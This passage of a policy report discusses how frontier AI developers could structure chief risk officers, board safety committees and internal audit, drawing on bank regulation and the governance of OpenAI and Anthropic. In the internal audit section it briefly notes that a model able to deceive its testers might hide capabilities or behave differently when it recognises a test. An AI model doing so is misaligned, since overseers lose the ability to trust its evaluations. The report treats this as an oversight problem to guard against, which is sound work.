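A reporting line to the board is of little use if the chief executive can fire the officer for using it. Under the OCC's standards, the board or its risk committee therefore approves any decision to appoint or remove the officer. The chief executive can still propose a candidate. That seems sensible, since the officer and the chief executive have to work together, and other executives might exclude an officer whom the directors chose without consulting the chief executive.

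Board approval doesn't stop a chief executive from cutting the officer's staff or withholding test results. Under the OCC's standards, the risk unit should maintain enough staff to do its job, and executives who run business units may not oversee it. A developer could also require the committee to approve the officer's budget and to meet any departing officer without management present. That meeting would cost almost nothing and would help directors distinguish an ordinary career move from a resignation over safety.

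The officer's pay is harder to set well at an AI company than at a bank. Regulation YY requires the officer's pay and other incentives to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks. Young technology companies pay senior staff largely in shares, and a successful release can raise the value of those shares. An officer with a large shareholding might lose more from a month's delay to a release than from years of lower salary. The company could pay the officer mostly in cash or make the shares available only after several years. It should not tie any bonus to a release date.

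The chief risk officer should earn about as much as the head of research, but in a different form, because other executives may read low pay as a sign of low rank. Researchers who study bank risk officers use the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's as a measure of power inside the firm.

### Whether the officer can stop a release

The bank rules do not explicitly let the officer veto particular transactions. The officer's power comes mostly from limits set in advance, which business units are supposed to stay within. If a trading desk exceeds its limit, the officer can point to the breach without having to prove that the trade is a bad idea.

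There are good reasons to let the risk officer object to a release and escalate the objection, but not veto the release. The executive who wants the release stays fully responsible for it and can't claim afterwards that the risk officer approved it. The officer also stays out of the first line, so they can criticise the decision later without criticising their own work. An officer with a veto would face intense pressure to approve each release, perhaps with a competitor's launch days away.

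But a frontier developer may have less chance than a bank to correct a mistake. A bank can often sell a risky position, though perhaps at a loss. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot recall the copies. Even a model available only through the company's servers could give someone dangerous help before the company withdrew it, so an objection that reaches the board a week after release may come too late.

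A temporary hold seems the best compromise. The officer could stop a release for, say, ten days, and the board committee would have to hear both sides and decide within that time. If it did not, the hold would continue. The officer could not cancel a release, and the chief executive could not go ahead with one before the directors had decided. Some officers would use holds too freely, but the committee would see each case and could replace an officer whose objections were consistently poor.

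Training runs need a slightly different rule. The company can usually save a model's state and resume training later, so a pause doesn't destroy the work, though it leaves expensive computers idle unless the company has other work for them. Researchers may also start using a partly trained model internally, so an officer who waits for the release date could miss risks that already exist inside the company. The officer's power should apply to tests at agreed points during training and to the first internal use of the model.

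Preparation would make either kind of hold less disruptive. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers model the risks, set thresholds and predict the necessary safeguards before the final training run. Once the model exists, developers would then mainly have to take the measurements and run an open-ended search for unexpected dangers. If the officer has already approved the test method, the company has less to argue about in the last week.

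### One objection under each reporting line

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. Its safety framework requires stronger filters if novices using the model can complete at least 40% of the steps in a harmless exercise that imitates work on a pathogen. In the test, they complete 37%. The head of research counts this as a pass. The chief risk officer notices that each novice had only two hours, suspects that a full day would push the score above 40%, and asks for a new test that would take two weeks. The chief executive sides with the head of research.

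If the officer reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive's decision is final. The company releases the model on schedule. At the next quarterly meeting, the directors see an accurate slide showing that the model passed every threshold. The officer can resign or go to a regulator, but has no ordinary way to tell the board that the test was too short. But if the officer was wrong, the company has avoided an unnecessary delay of about four days.

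Suppose instead that the officer reports only to the board. Nobody on the executive team is obliged to keep the officer informed, so the officer gets the test report only three days before the release. The officer calls the committee's chair, who calls the chief executive, who has not heard about the objection before. The directors have the officer's memo and a rushed reply from the executives. They may well order the new test, since they have no time to find out whether it is necessary. The research team may be less willing to share early results with the officer next time.

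With a dual reporting line, the officer sees the results on the first day and raises the problem with the head of research, then the chief executive. The testers might agree to extend the test for a few of the novices, which could settle the question without involving the board. If the chief executive still refuses, the officer has to send the disagreement and the chief executive's reply to the committee, which meets on the fifth day. The committee could order the new test, let the company release the model to a small group of customers in the meantime, or decide that 37% is good enough.

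Even with a dual reporting line, the chief executive could bring the release forward to the fourth day unless the officer can impose a hold. Regulation YY requires the risk committee to meet at least quarterly, and more often if necessary, but a developer that releases models every few months would also need a rule for calling a meeting within days.

### What studies of banks found

All the main studies of bank risk officers use data from before the 2014 rules took effect, so none tests those rules. Their findings seem to conflict at first.

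Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. The index does not cover whom the officer reported to.

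The researchers then looked at tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. For a company with average tail risk, that would be a drop from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

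It is unclear how much of this was due to the officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the committee, the officer's pay mainly predicted higher profits during the crisis. The lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher share returns were mainly associated with the committee's quality. When they compared each company with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone had a significant link to tail risk. The study is therefore stronger evidence for combining a strong officer with an active, experienced committee than for having either alone.

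A cautious company might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of such persistent differences in culture. Companies that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than others did. The main result held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes stable differences of this kind. It also held when they predicted a company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. This method is valid only if changes at similar companies affected a company's later risk solely through its own risk management. That is plausible, but companies of similar size may also face the same regulators and markets. Ellul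 and Yerramilli's conclusion that changes in companies' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result seems fair.

The most direct evidence on reporting lines comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), which studied up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board performed better, as measured by share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital). This supports giving the officer access to the board, but selection is a bigger worry here because the comparison covers a single crisis. A board that wanted to hear from its risk officer before 2007 was probably more careful in other ways too. The study also can't show whether a dual reporting line works better than reporting to the board alone, because it only compares officers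 who report to the board with those who don't.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking around the turn of the century, and that these banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then rose sharply. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a mortgage or an interest rate.) The study covered the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

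The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the new officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them do that. In a summary by the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes officers who used derivatives to raise risk to the edge of the allowable limits, which cut into the bank's margin for error. The second is moral licensing, the tendency to behave less carefully after doing something responsible. Once a bank had a risk officer, other managers may have felt less need to watch risks themselves.

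Selection could also produce this pattern. A bank that plans to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan may have led to the appointment. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management. Pressure from regulators weakens this objection, since banks were not entirely free to choose when to appoint a risk officer. But the derivatives market was growing anyway, so the appointment may not have caused the rise that followed it.

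The three findings are compatible because the researchers studied different things and measured different outcomes. Pernell and her colleagues studied what happened after banks created the post, Ellul and Yerramilli studied how senior the officer was and how good the committee was, and Aebi and his colleagues studied the reporting line. A bank can hold more derivatives and still suffer smaller losses, for instance because it uses some of them as insurance or manages them better. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, companies that traded more derivatives did not have higher tail risk. Every company in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so having one can't explain why some came through the crisis better than others.

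Chief risk officers can do quite different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank risk officers, describes some who wanted to influence major decisions as experts and others who tried to build risk into the way the bank measured performance.

For an AI developer, the evidence weakly favours a senior officer with direct access to an active board committee, but it does not support creating the title alone. Judging by the study of derivatives, a risk officer who sees the job as helping each model pass the tests might approve a two-hour exercise because it produces a score of 37%, and researchers might stop worrying about borderline results because the risk team has cleared them. The job description should therefore require the officer to keep catastrophic risk below the board's limit with a margin to spare, and should leave the heads of research and product responsible for the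 risks they create.

The comparison with banks is also limited because AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate whether risk officers prevent them. In banking, researchers and risk officers can learn from frequent losses, because about a dozen trading days a year fall in the worst 5% for a share.

### Eight months without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after going without a chief risk officer for much of the previous year. According to the bank's proxy statement, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), Laura Izurieta stopped serving as chief risk officer in April 2022 and left the company in October. Kim Olson took over in December. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Olson worked in New York, across the country from most of the bank's other leaders.

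The vacancy came at a particularly bad time, because the bank was exposed to rising interest rates and rates rose quickly that year. But the case is weak evidence that a risk officer would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the bank's board and management had failed to manage their risks, and it criticised its own supervisors for missing some weaknesses and doing too little about others. Wishnick reports that the board's risk committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to higher rates. An officer who objected would have had to appeal to that same committee. The vacancy may have been a symptom of a board that did not take risk seriously enough, as well as a problem in itself. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

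Regulation YY requires a company to appoint a risk officer, but the section on the post sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and does not require a deputy. A frontier developer may release several models in eight months, so it should have rules for a vacancy from the start. It could name a deputy with the same access to the board, require the chief executive to report a vacancy to the committee at once, and bar releases that need the officer's review until somebody is doing the job. The last rule would also give the chief executive a strong reason to find a replacement.

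### Risk officers at AI developers

In June 2026 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was still the only dedicated executive risk role among the large American developers. The officer shares the release decision with the chief executive, which is more power than the bank rules give a chief risk officer. If both must agree, the officer has a veto. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can block it. Anthropic's officer also has a route to the board. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, the officer was to propose changes to the directors and promptly notify them of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm.

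The role looks weaker on independence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A bank following the OCC's standards could not do the equivalent, because those standards bar executives who run a business unit from overseeing the risk unit. Anthropic's choice has some advantages, since a co-founder is hard to ignore, understands the models and can speak to the chief executive as an equal. But a scientist who helps to build a model and then decides whether it is safe enough to release is checking their own work, and a veto does not help if the person holding it shares the researchers' enthusiasm.

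OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group, rather than a single officer, to challenge its researchers. A group is harder to intimidate than one person and can draw on more expertise, but each member can more easily leave an uncomfortable decision to someone else. OpenAI could keep the group and make one executive outside research and product responsible for telling the board committee whenever the leadership rejects the group's advice. This would help the directors learn of disputes early enough to use their power to reverse decisions.

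At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer and can approve releases. In banking terms, the head of a business unit supervises the risk officer, who sometimes decides to take risks. The OCC's standards rule out this arrangement most clearly. Meta could fix the first problem by having the director report to its chief executive and a board committee, and the second by removing the director's power to approve releases.

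Outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI whether one person holds a comparable post. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mention a related role but don't describe it in detail. Some of these companies probably have risk staff whom their frameworks don't mention, but employees and regulators cannot hold a company to a role it hasn't described.

Anthropic has the strongest post of any developer but has not asked for a law that would require its rivals to match it. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have each large developer name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework, which would at least give regulators a contact. Like the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act, the proposal does not require the officer to be independent of research or to have access to the board. A legislator who wanted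 the bank model could add that the officer may not run research or product development, that the board approves the officer's appointment, pay and removal, and that the officer must report serious disagreements with the chief executive to the board. None of these additions requires a way to measure catastrophic risk, and a developer could adopt all of them at its next board meeting.

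## Setting up the board committee and internal audit

A chief risk officer who takes an objection to the board needs directors who can understand it and decide quickly. In the dispute over the 37% test score, the committee had only days to decide, and few boards could decide well that fast without preparation. Directors who hear only from the executives and the risk officer have little basis for judging who is right, and internal audit can give them a third account.

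### What the committee needs

Committee members should be independent of the founders as well as management. Under stock exchange rules, independence depends mostly on whether a director works for the company, is related to its executives or does significant business with it. A founder's old friend could pass that test, and so could an early investor whose fortune depends on the next release. The company should pay committee members mainly in cash, for the same reason it should pay the risk officer that way. It also matters who can remove members, because a director who would lose the seat by voting against the founders is not independent of them.

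At least two committee members should be able to read a test report without help. If only one can, the others will tend to defer to that person. Ellul and Yerramilli judged bank risk committees partly by their independent directors' financial experience. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be experience in testing models or securing computer systems. Many people with that experience have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or receive research money from one. A company may therefore have to choose between an expert with a slight conflict of interest and an independent director who needs advice.

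The committee therefore needs its own advisers and a budget that management can't cut. A testing specialist could probably say within a day whether two hours was long enough for the novices in the example. But agreeing on confidentiality and security terms could take weeks, so the committee should sign up its advisers before a dispute arises.

A fixed schedule of reports makes it harder for executives to decide what the directors hear. The committee could ask for the following:

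| When | What the committee receives | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Test results against each danger threshold, and how close each model came | Chief risk officer |
| Every quarter | New audit findings and overdue repairs | Head of internal audit |
| Before the first internal use and the public release of a major model | Test results, remaining risks and any objections | The executive who owns the release, with a separate opinion from the risk officer |
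| Every year | Proposed changes to the safety framework, and the next audit plan | Risk officer and head of internal audit |
| Within a day | Any serious incident or breach of the framework | Risk officer |

The committee should also meet separately with the risk officer, the head of internal audit and any outside auditor at every regular meeting, with no other executives in the room. If these sessions happen only on request, anyone who asks for one alerts the chief executive that something is wrong.

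Finally, the company should put the committee's power over releases in writing. The text should cover internal use as well as public release, and say what happens if the committee fails to decide in time. It should also say whether the committee can stop a model that has passed every test in the safety framework. Without that power, the directors can't do much about a framework whose thresholds are too high. A part-time committee can't review every minor update, though, so it could leave those to management and the risk officer and decide only on substantially more capable models.

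### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later did most of its work through a for-profit arm. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that arm. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and reviewed the plan. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, subject to conditions.

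Several of the conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This is the clearest written power over releases that any frontier developer's directors are known to have.

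The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the new structure. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

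On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, called this a "critical foundational requirement". The rule addresses Wishnick's concern about directors who put shareholders first, although nobody can easily check what a director had in mind when voting.

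The company's management cannot lawfully overrule the committee, but the nonprofit's board probably can. The board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution in September 2024, and could presumably pass another to change those powers or replace the members. The California agreement requires the board to notify the state's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but has no similar rule for replacing a member.

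Most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board. The conditions required only two of them, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. So if the committee blocked a valuable release, the people who could replace its members might be mostly the same people who oversee the company's finances. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their separate duties. A stronger safeguard would require a majority of the nonprofit's directors to have no seat on the company's board, or allow committee members to be removed only for misconduct.

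The committee may also miss problems because the chair's rights depend largely on what executives send to the company's board. If executives don't tell the directors about a borderline test, the chair may not hear of it either. The nonprofit can ask for access to the company's models, research and employees, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs. The committee could use that right to have its own advisers repeat a test.

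The conditions also don't specify whether the committee can stop employees from using a new model internally. The committee could argue that it can, because its remit covers development as well as deployment. This matters because OpenAI has completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on OpenAI. An unused veto is hard to interpret, since executives may already be avoiding releases that the committee would block. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often the committee has asked for more tests, stronger safeguards or a delay.

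The two attorneys general give the arrangement some outside support. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a California court would hear any dispute. These terms don't let an attorney general order OpenAI to hold back a model, but an attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaches them by weakening the committee.

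### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's best-known safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now choose most of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would gain this power over time. Anthropic designed the trust to have five members with no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

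Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes how the trust fits with the company's shareholders. The trust holds Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, receive one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Neither class gives its holder any share of the profits. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

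Ordinary investors therefore can't force Anthropic to replace cautious directors, even if they all vote together. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a small group.

The trust acts mainly through the directors it elects, though it also has a say over decisions that depend on competitors' conduct. It is not a board committee and does not review each release. If Anthropic forms a safety committee, the full board would normally choose the members and could replace them, and the trust could replace most of the board. A chief executive who wanted to overrule the committee would therefore need the support of at least some of the trust's directors, provided the trust had filled its seats.

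In October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Just before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) listed the board's seven seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, an investors' representative held a third, and the trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. With the vacancy, they were only three of six directors, and under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties. In the new filing, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, so a vacancy could again leave its appointees without a majority of the sitting directors. Anthropic could solve this by barring the board from overruling a safety committee while any of the trust's seats is empty.

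The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that they can, but that the founders cannot do it alone. Employees might act as a check on the founders, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. But many also own shares that a successful release would make more valuable, and they work for the founders, who would be asking for their votes.

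Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' control lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, according to loops, so outsiders cannot check every way someone could change or dissolve the trust. No public official has a role at Anthropic comparable to the attorneys general's role at OpenAI.

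Expertise is another concern. The filing describes trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The three directors they had appointed by October came from Netflix, corporate finance and the drug industry. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has useful experience of deciding whether a risky product is ready. But none of the three has been a career AI researcher, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. A committee of these directors would be more independent of the founders than most, but it would depend heavily on its advisers to judge a test. The trust could use the vacant seat to appoint someone who has tested frontier models.

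Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, so a safety committee should have a different chair and set its own agenda. The filing also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company". Nasdaq exempts such companies from needing a majority of independent directors, although their audit committees must still be independent. But a safety committee that included either Amodei would not meet the White House Accord's independence requirement.

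### What the accord's signatories can build on

The accord's six signatories have only weeks left to form their internal teams and convene their board committees. OpenAI could use either the nonprofit's safety committee or the company's Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, which the California agreement requires. The safety committee is the better choice because it can stop a release, but it should also receive the other committee's audit reports. Anthropic can draw on the directors its trust elects.

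Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies with independent audit committees, which could take on AI safety quickly. Their members usually know more about accounting than about risks such as biological weapons, and they already have a full agenda. Meta has a further problem, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes and could replace any director on the committee.

When a developer announces an internal team, the most useful detail will be whom the team reports to. A team that reports to the head of research may do valuable work, but it belongs to the first line and cannot give the board an independent opinion of that line.

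### Internal audit from charter to follow-up

Internal audit begins with a charter, a short document that the board or its committee approves. It states what the auditors may examine, whom they report to and what access they have. Under the profession's standards, auditors should be able to see any records and systems and speak to any staff they need. The committee should approve the appointment, pay and removal of the head of internal audit, as it does for the chief risk officer.

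The team then has to decide what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk-based method. The auditors first learn how the company works, then list its risks and rank them by likelihood and impact. For each major risk, they trace how harm could occur and note the points where the company could prevent it. If the risk is that criminals use a model for a huge cyberattack, those points include testing the model's hacking ability, filtering its answers, monitoring customers, responding to incidents and deciding whether to release the model. The team can audit each of these.

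The head of internal audit proposes a plan for the next year, which the board or its committee approves. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, the team spends 100 days on the hacking tests, 100 on the filters and 80 on incident response. If these are working days for one person, the total of 280 is slightly more than one auditor works in a year. A real plan would cover more subjects, but a developer could make a useful start with a few people.

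Suppose the plan includes the two-hour novice test from the previous section. The auditors would ask whether the test could detect the danger if run as written, and whether the staff ran it that way. To answer the first question, they might have a few novices try the exercise for a full day. To answer the second, they would compare the written procedure with the test records and interview the staff who ran the test. They might learn that the procedure called for eight hours and that a manager had cut the time to meet a launch date.

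In the report, the auditors tell management and the board what they found, how serious it is and what they recommend. The report also includes management's reply and the name of the person responsible for the fix. Here the auditors might rate the finding as high risk, recommend that only the risk officer be allowed to approve a shorter test, and ask the company to repeat the test on any model that passed the short version. If they had too little access to support a firm conclusion, they should say they can offer only "limited assurance", the profession's term for a weaker opinion.

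Afterwards the auditors should look at the next test to check that the repair works. A manager's email saying that the company has restored the eight-hour limit is not enough. If the deadline passes without a repair, the auditors should tell the committee.

### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, analyse four choices a developer has to make when setting up this function. They rely on auditing standards and examples from other industries because they had no results from internal audit at frontier developers. Their conclusions are sensible starting points, but nobody has tested them at an AI lab.

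**What to audit.** The auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. Auditing the model means checking its capability tests and filters. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and can delay releases, and the findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways past the filters. Auditing the systems includes checking who can copy the model's weights and whether monitoring staff notice misuse. It uses established cybersecurity methods, and the findings last longer. Auditing decision-making is cheapest because it relies mainly on documents and interviews, and decision-making structures change slowly.

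The cheap option can mislead if the auditors stop there. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it failed to fix a known software weakness that attackers then exploited. Gomez and colleagues favour combining all three levels. A small team could do this by following one release from the first test to the final decision, which would show whether the directors' papers matched the test records.

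**Who does the work.** A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each option as follows:

| Staffing | Doubts about independence | Lack of expertise | Risk to secret information | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
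| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company and can work within its existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm brings experience and can start quickly, but it has to receive sensitive material and may not understand how the company really works. It might also hope to sell the company consulting services, so the "low" rating for doubts about the firm's independence seems generous.

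Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The head can keep the most secret material inside the company and hire, for example, a biosecurity expert for a month. This seems right for most developers. However, the head could choose specialists likely to be friendly, so the committee should approve the main ones. A developer can also change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

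**How often to audit.** Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. That schedule is slow for AI, where major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. A developer releasing models at that pace would release about three between annual audits. Staff numbers can also change quickly. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow procedures written for a much smaller company.

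Each extra audit would take the same safety researchers away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for decision-making and stable systems, and more frequent ones for a few fast-changing risks. Software could check some controls continuously, for example by tracking who has opened the files that hold a model's weights. This is less disruptive, but the software is costly to build and someone then has to audit it. A focused review of a new problem takes about six to eight weeks, so internal audit usually can't settle a dispute ten days before a release. Internal audit is more useful for checking the test method beforehand.

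**What the auditors can see.** Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, but they mainly show how the company is supposed to work. Written procedures give more detail but could help an attacker if they leaked. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues note that Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but that auditors found systematic failures to follow them. The most sensitive material includes a model's weights, system logs and detailed test results. Without any of it, auditors cannot check the model itself and can say much less about the systems around it.

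Companies can limit the danger without refusing access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. For another model, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous, and made recommendations without handling the weights. An auditor could also work on a monitored computer from which nobody can copy files. A review of the method alone can show that a test is well designed, but not that the staff ran it properly.

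### Schuett's argument and its limits

Schuett argues for internal audit as a way to inform the board and check compliance with the safety framework. He also supports it with four reasons to distrust a developer's own model tests. The developer may not test for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not hold in the outside world. The people who built the model may play down a worrying score. Most tests record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might hide an ability.

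Internal auditors could respond to each problem. They could compare the list of tests with those of other developers, try to predict new results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret the scores. Auditors with enough technical skill could also check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Comparing test lists and attending meetings are probably the most practical, because they need little new science. Checking whether a model behaves differently under test is still difficult even for specialists.

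Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive whistleblower reports. An engineer who believes a manager is hiding a dangerous result may not want to tell that manager's boss or send secret material to a journalist. The engineer could instead tell an auditor who answers to the board, which can keep the information inside the company. This would add to legal whistleblower protections but should not replace them, since the board might ignore the report too.

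Schuett first concedes that internal audit adds friction. Executives and researchers may find it annoying, and a serious finding could delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

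The reply is convincing from society's point of view but less so from the company's. Bard's mistakes were embarrassing but not catastrophic, and a developer that waits three months may lose customers to a rival that does not. Auditing test methods between releases would avoid some of the delay. The remaining delay would still put the developer at a disadvantage, which is one reason Schuett expects that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that regulation may eventually have to require internal audit.

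The second limit is capture. Auditors may formally report to the board while senior managers influence them informally, for instance through friendships or hints about the auditors' next jobs. Schuett calls independence a continuing challenge for every internal audit team and recommends adding outside auditors and testers. They help only if they also report to the committee and the internal team does not control everything they see. The committee could ask an outside reviewer to repeat one internal audit each year and compare the findings.

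The third limit is that the benefits depend on the auditors' expertise, and few candidates know both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests that developers hire professional auditors and train them in AI, and hire AI governance experts and train them in auditing. He adds that AI tools could help the team. A mixed team seems the best available option, but, as in the risk unit, researchers who join it should not assess their own recent work. If the auditors use the developer's own model to search its records, they should check a sample by hand, because they may be investigating that same model.

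Adding more auditors does not always help. Schuett warns that directors can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when internal auditors, compliance staff and outside testers all send separate reports in different terms. He recommends that these groups share definitions and, where appropriate, submit a joint report. That report should still record disagreements. If internal audit accepts the two-hour test and an outside tester does not, the directors need to know before they vote on the release.

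## Deciding which events trigger an audit

An internal audit team can open a review whenever the board committee wants one. An outside auditor usually works to a date set by contract or law, so a developer or legislator has to decide in advance which events, called audit triggers, should bring the auditor in early. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit every year regardless of events, and Illinois has also chosen an annual audit. Events would also trigger the bill's adequacy assessments, which only very large developers would need.

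### How long an incident waits

Audits on fixed dates are easy to run because the developer can keep its safety staff free and the auditor can assemble a team in advance. Directors can also compare each year's report with the last one. Because these audits happen even when nothing seems wrong, they may find a problem that nobody inside the company has noticed.

The drawback of auditing on a fixed schedule is delay. If an audit starts every T months and an incident is equally likely at any time, the next audit starts up to T months after the incident, and T/2 months after it on average. The average delay is therefore six months with annual audits and three months with half-yearly ones. The delay would exceed a month for 92% of incidents under the annual schedule and 83% under the half-yearly one.

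More frequent audits would shorten the wait, but they would soon overlap. Cutting the average wait to two weeks would require an audit every four weeks, and even a focused review takes six to eight weeks.

Incidents probably cluster around training runs and launches, and a developer that knows when the auditors are coming can put off a risky experiment or tidy its records. The auditors could instead pick a random date within each half-year. This would raise the average wait between an incident and the next audit only from 3 months to 3.5, because random dates make the gaps between audits uneven and an incident is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The developer would have to agree to the terms of access beforehand, since negotiating them just before an audit would reveal the date.

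An audit triggered by an event can begin only after somebody notices the event and reports it, and the auditor has had time to start. That could take ten days. If nobody notices the event, no audit follows, so event triggers can supplement scheduled audits but not replace them.

### What each trigger catches and misses

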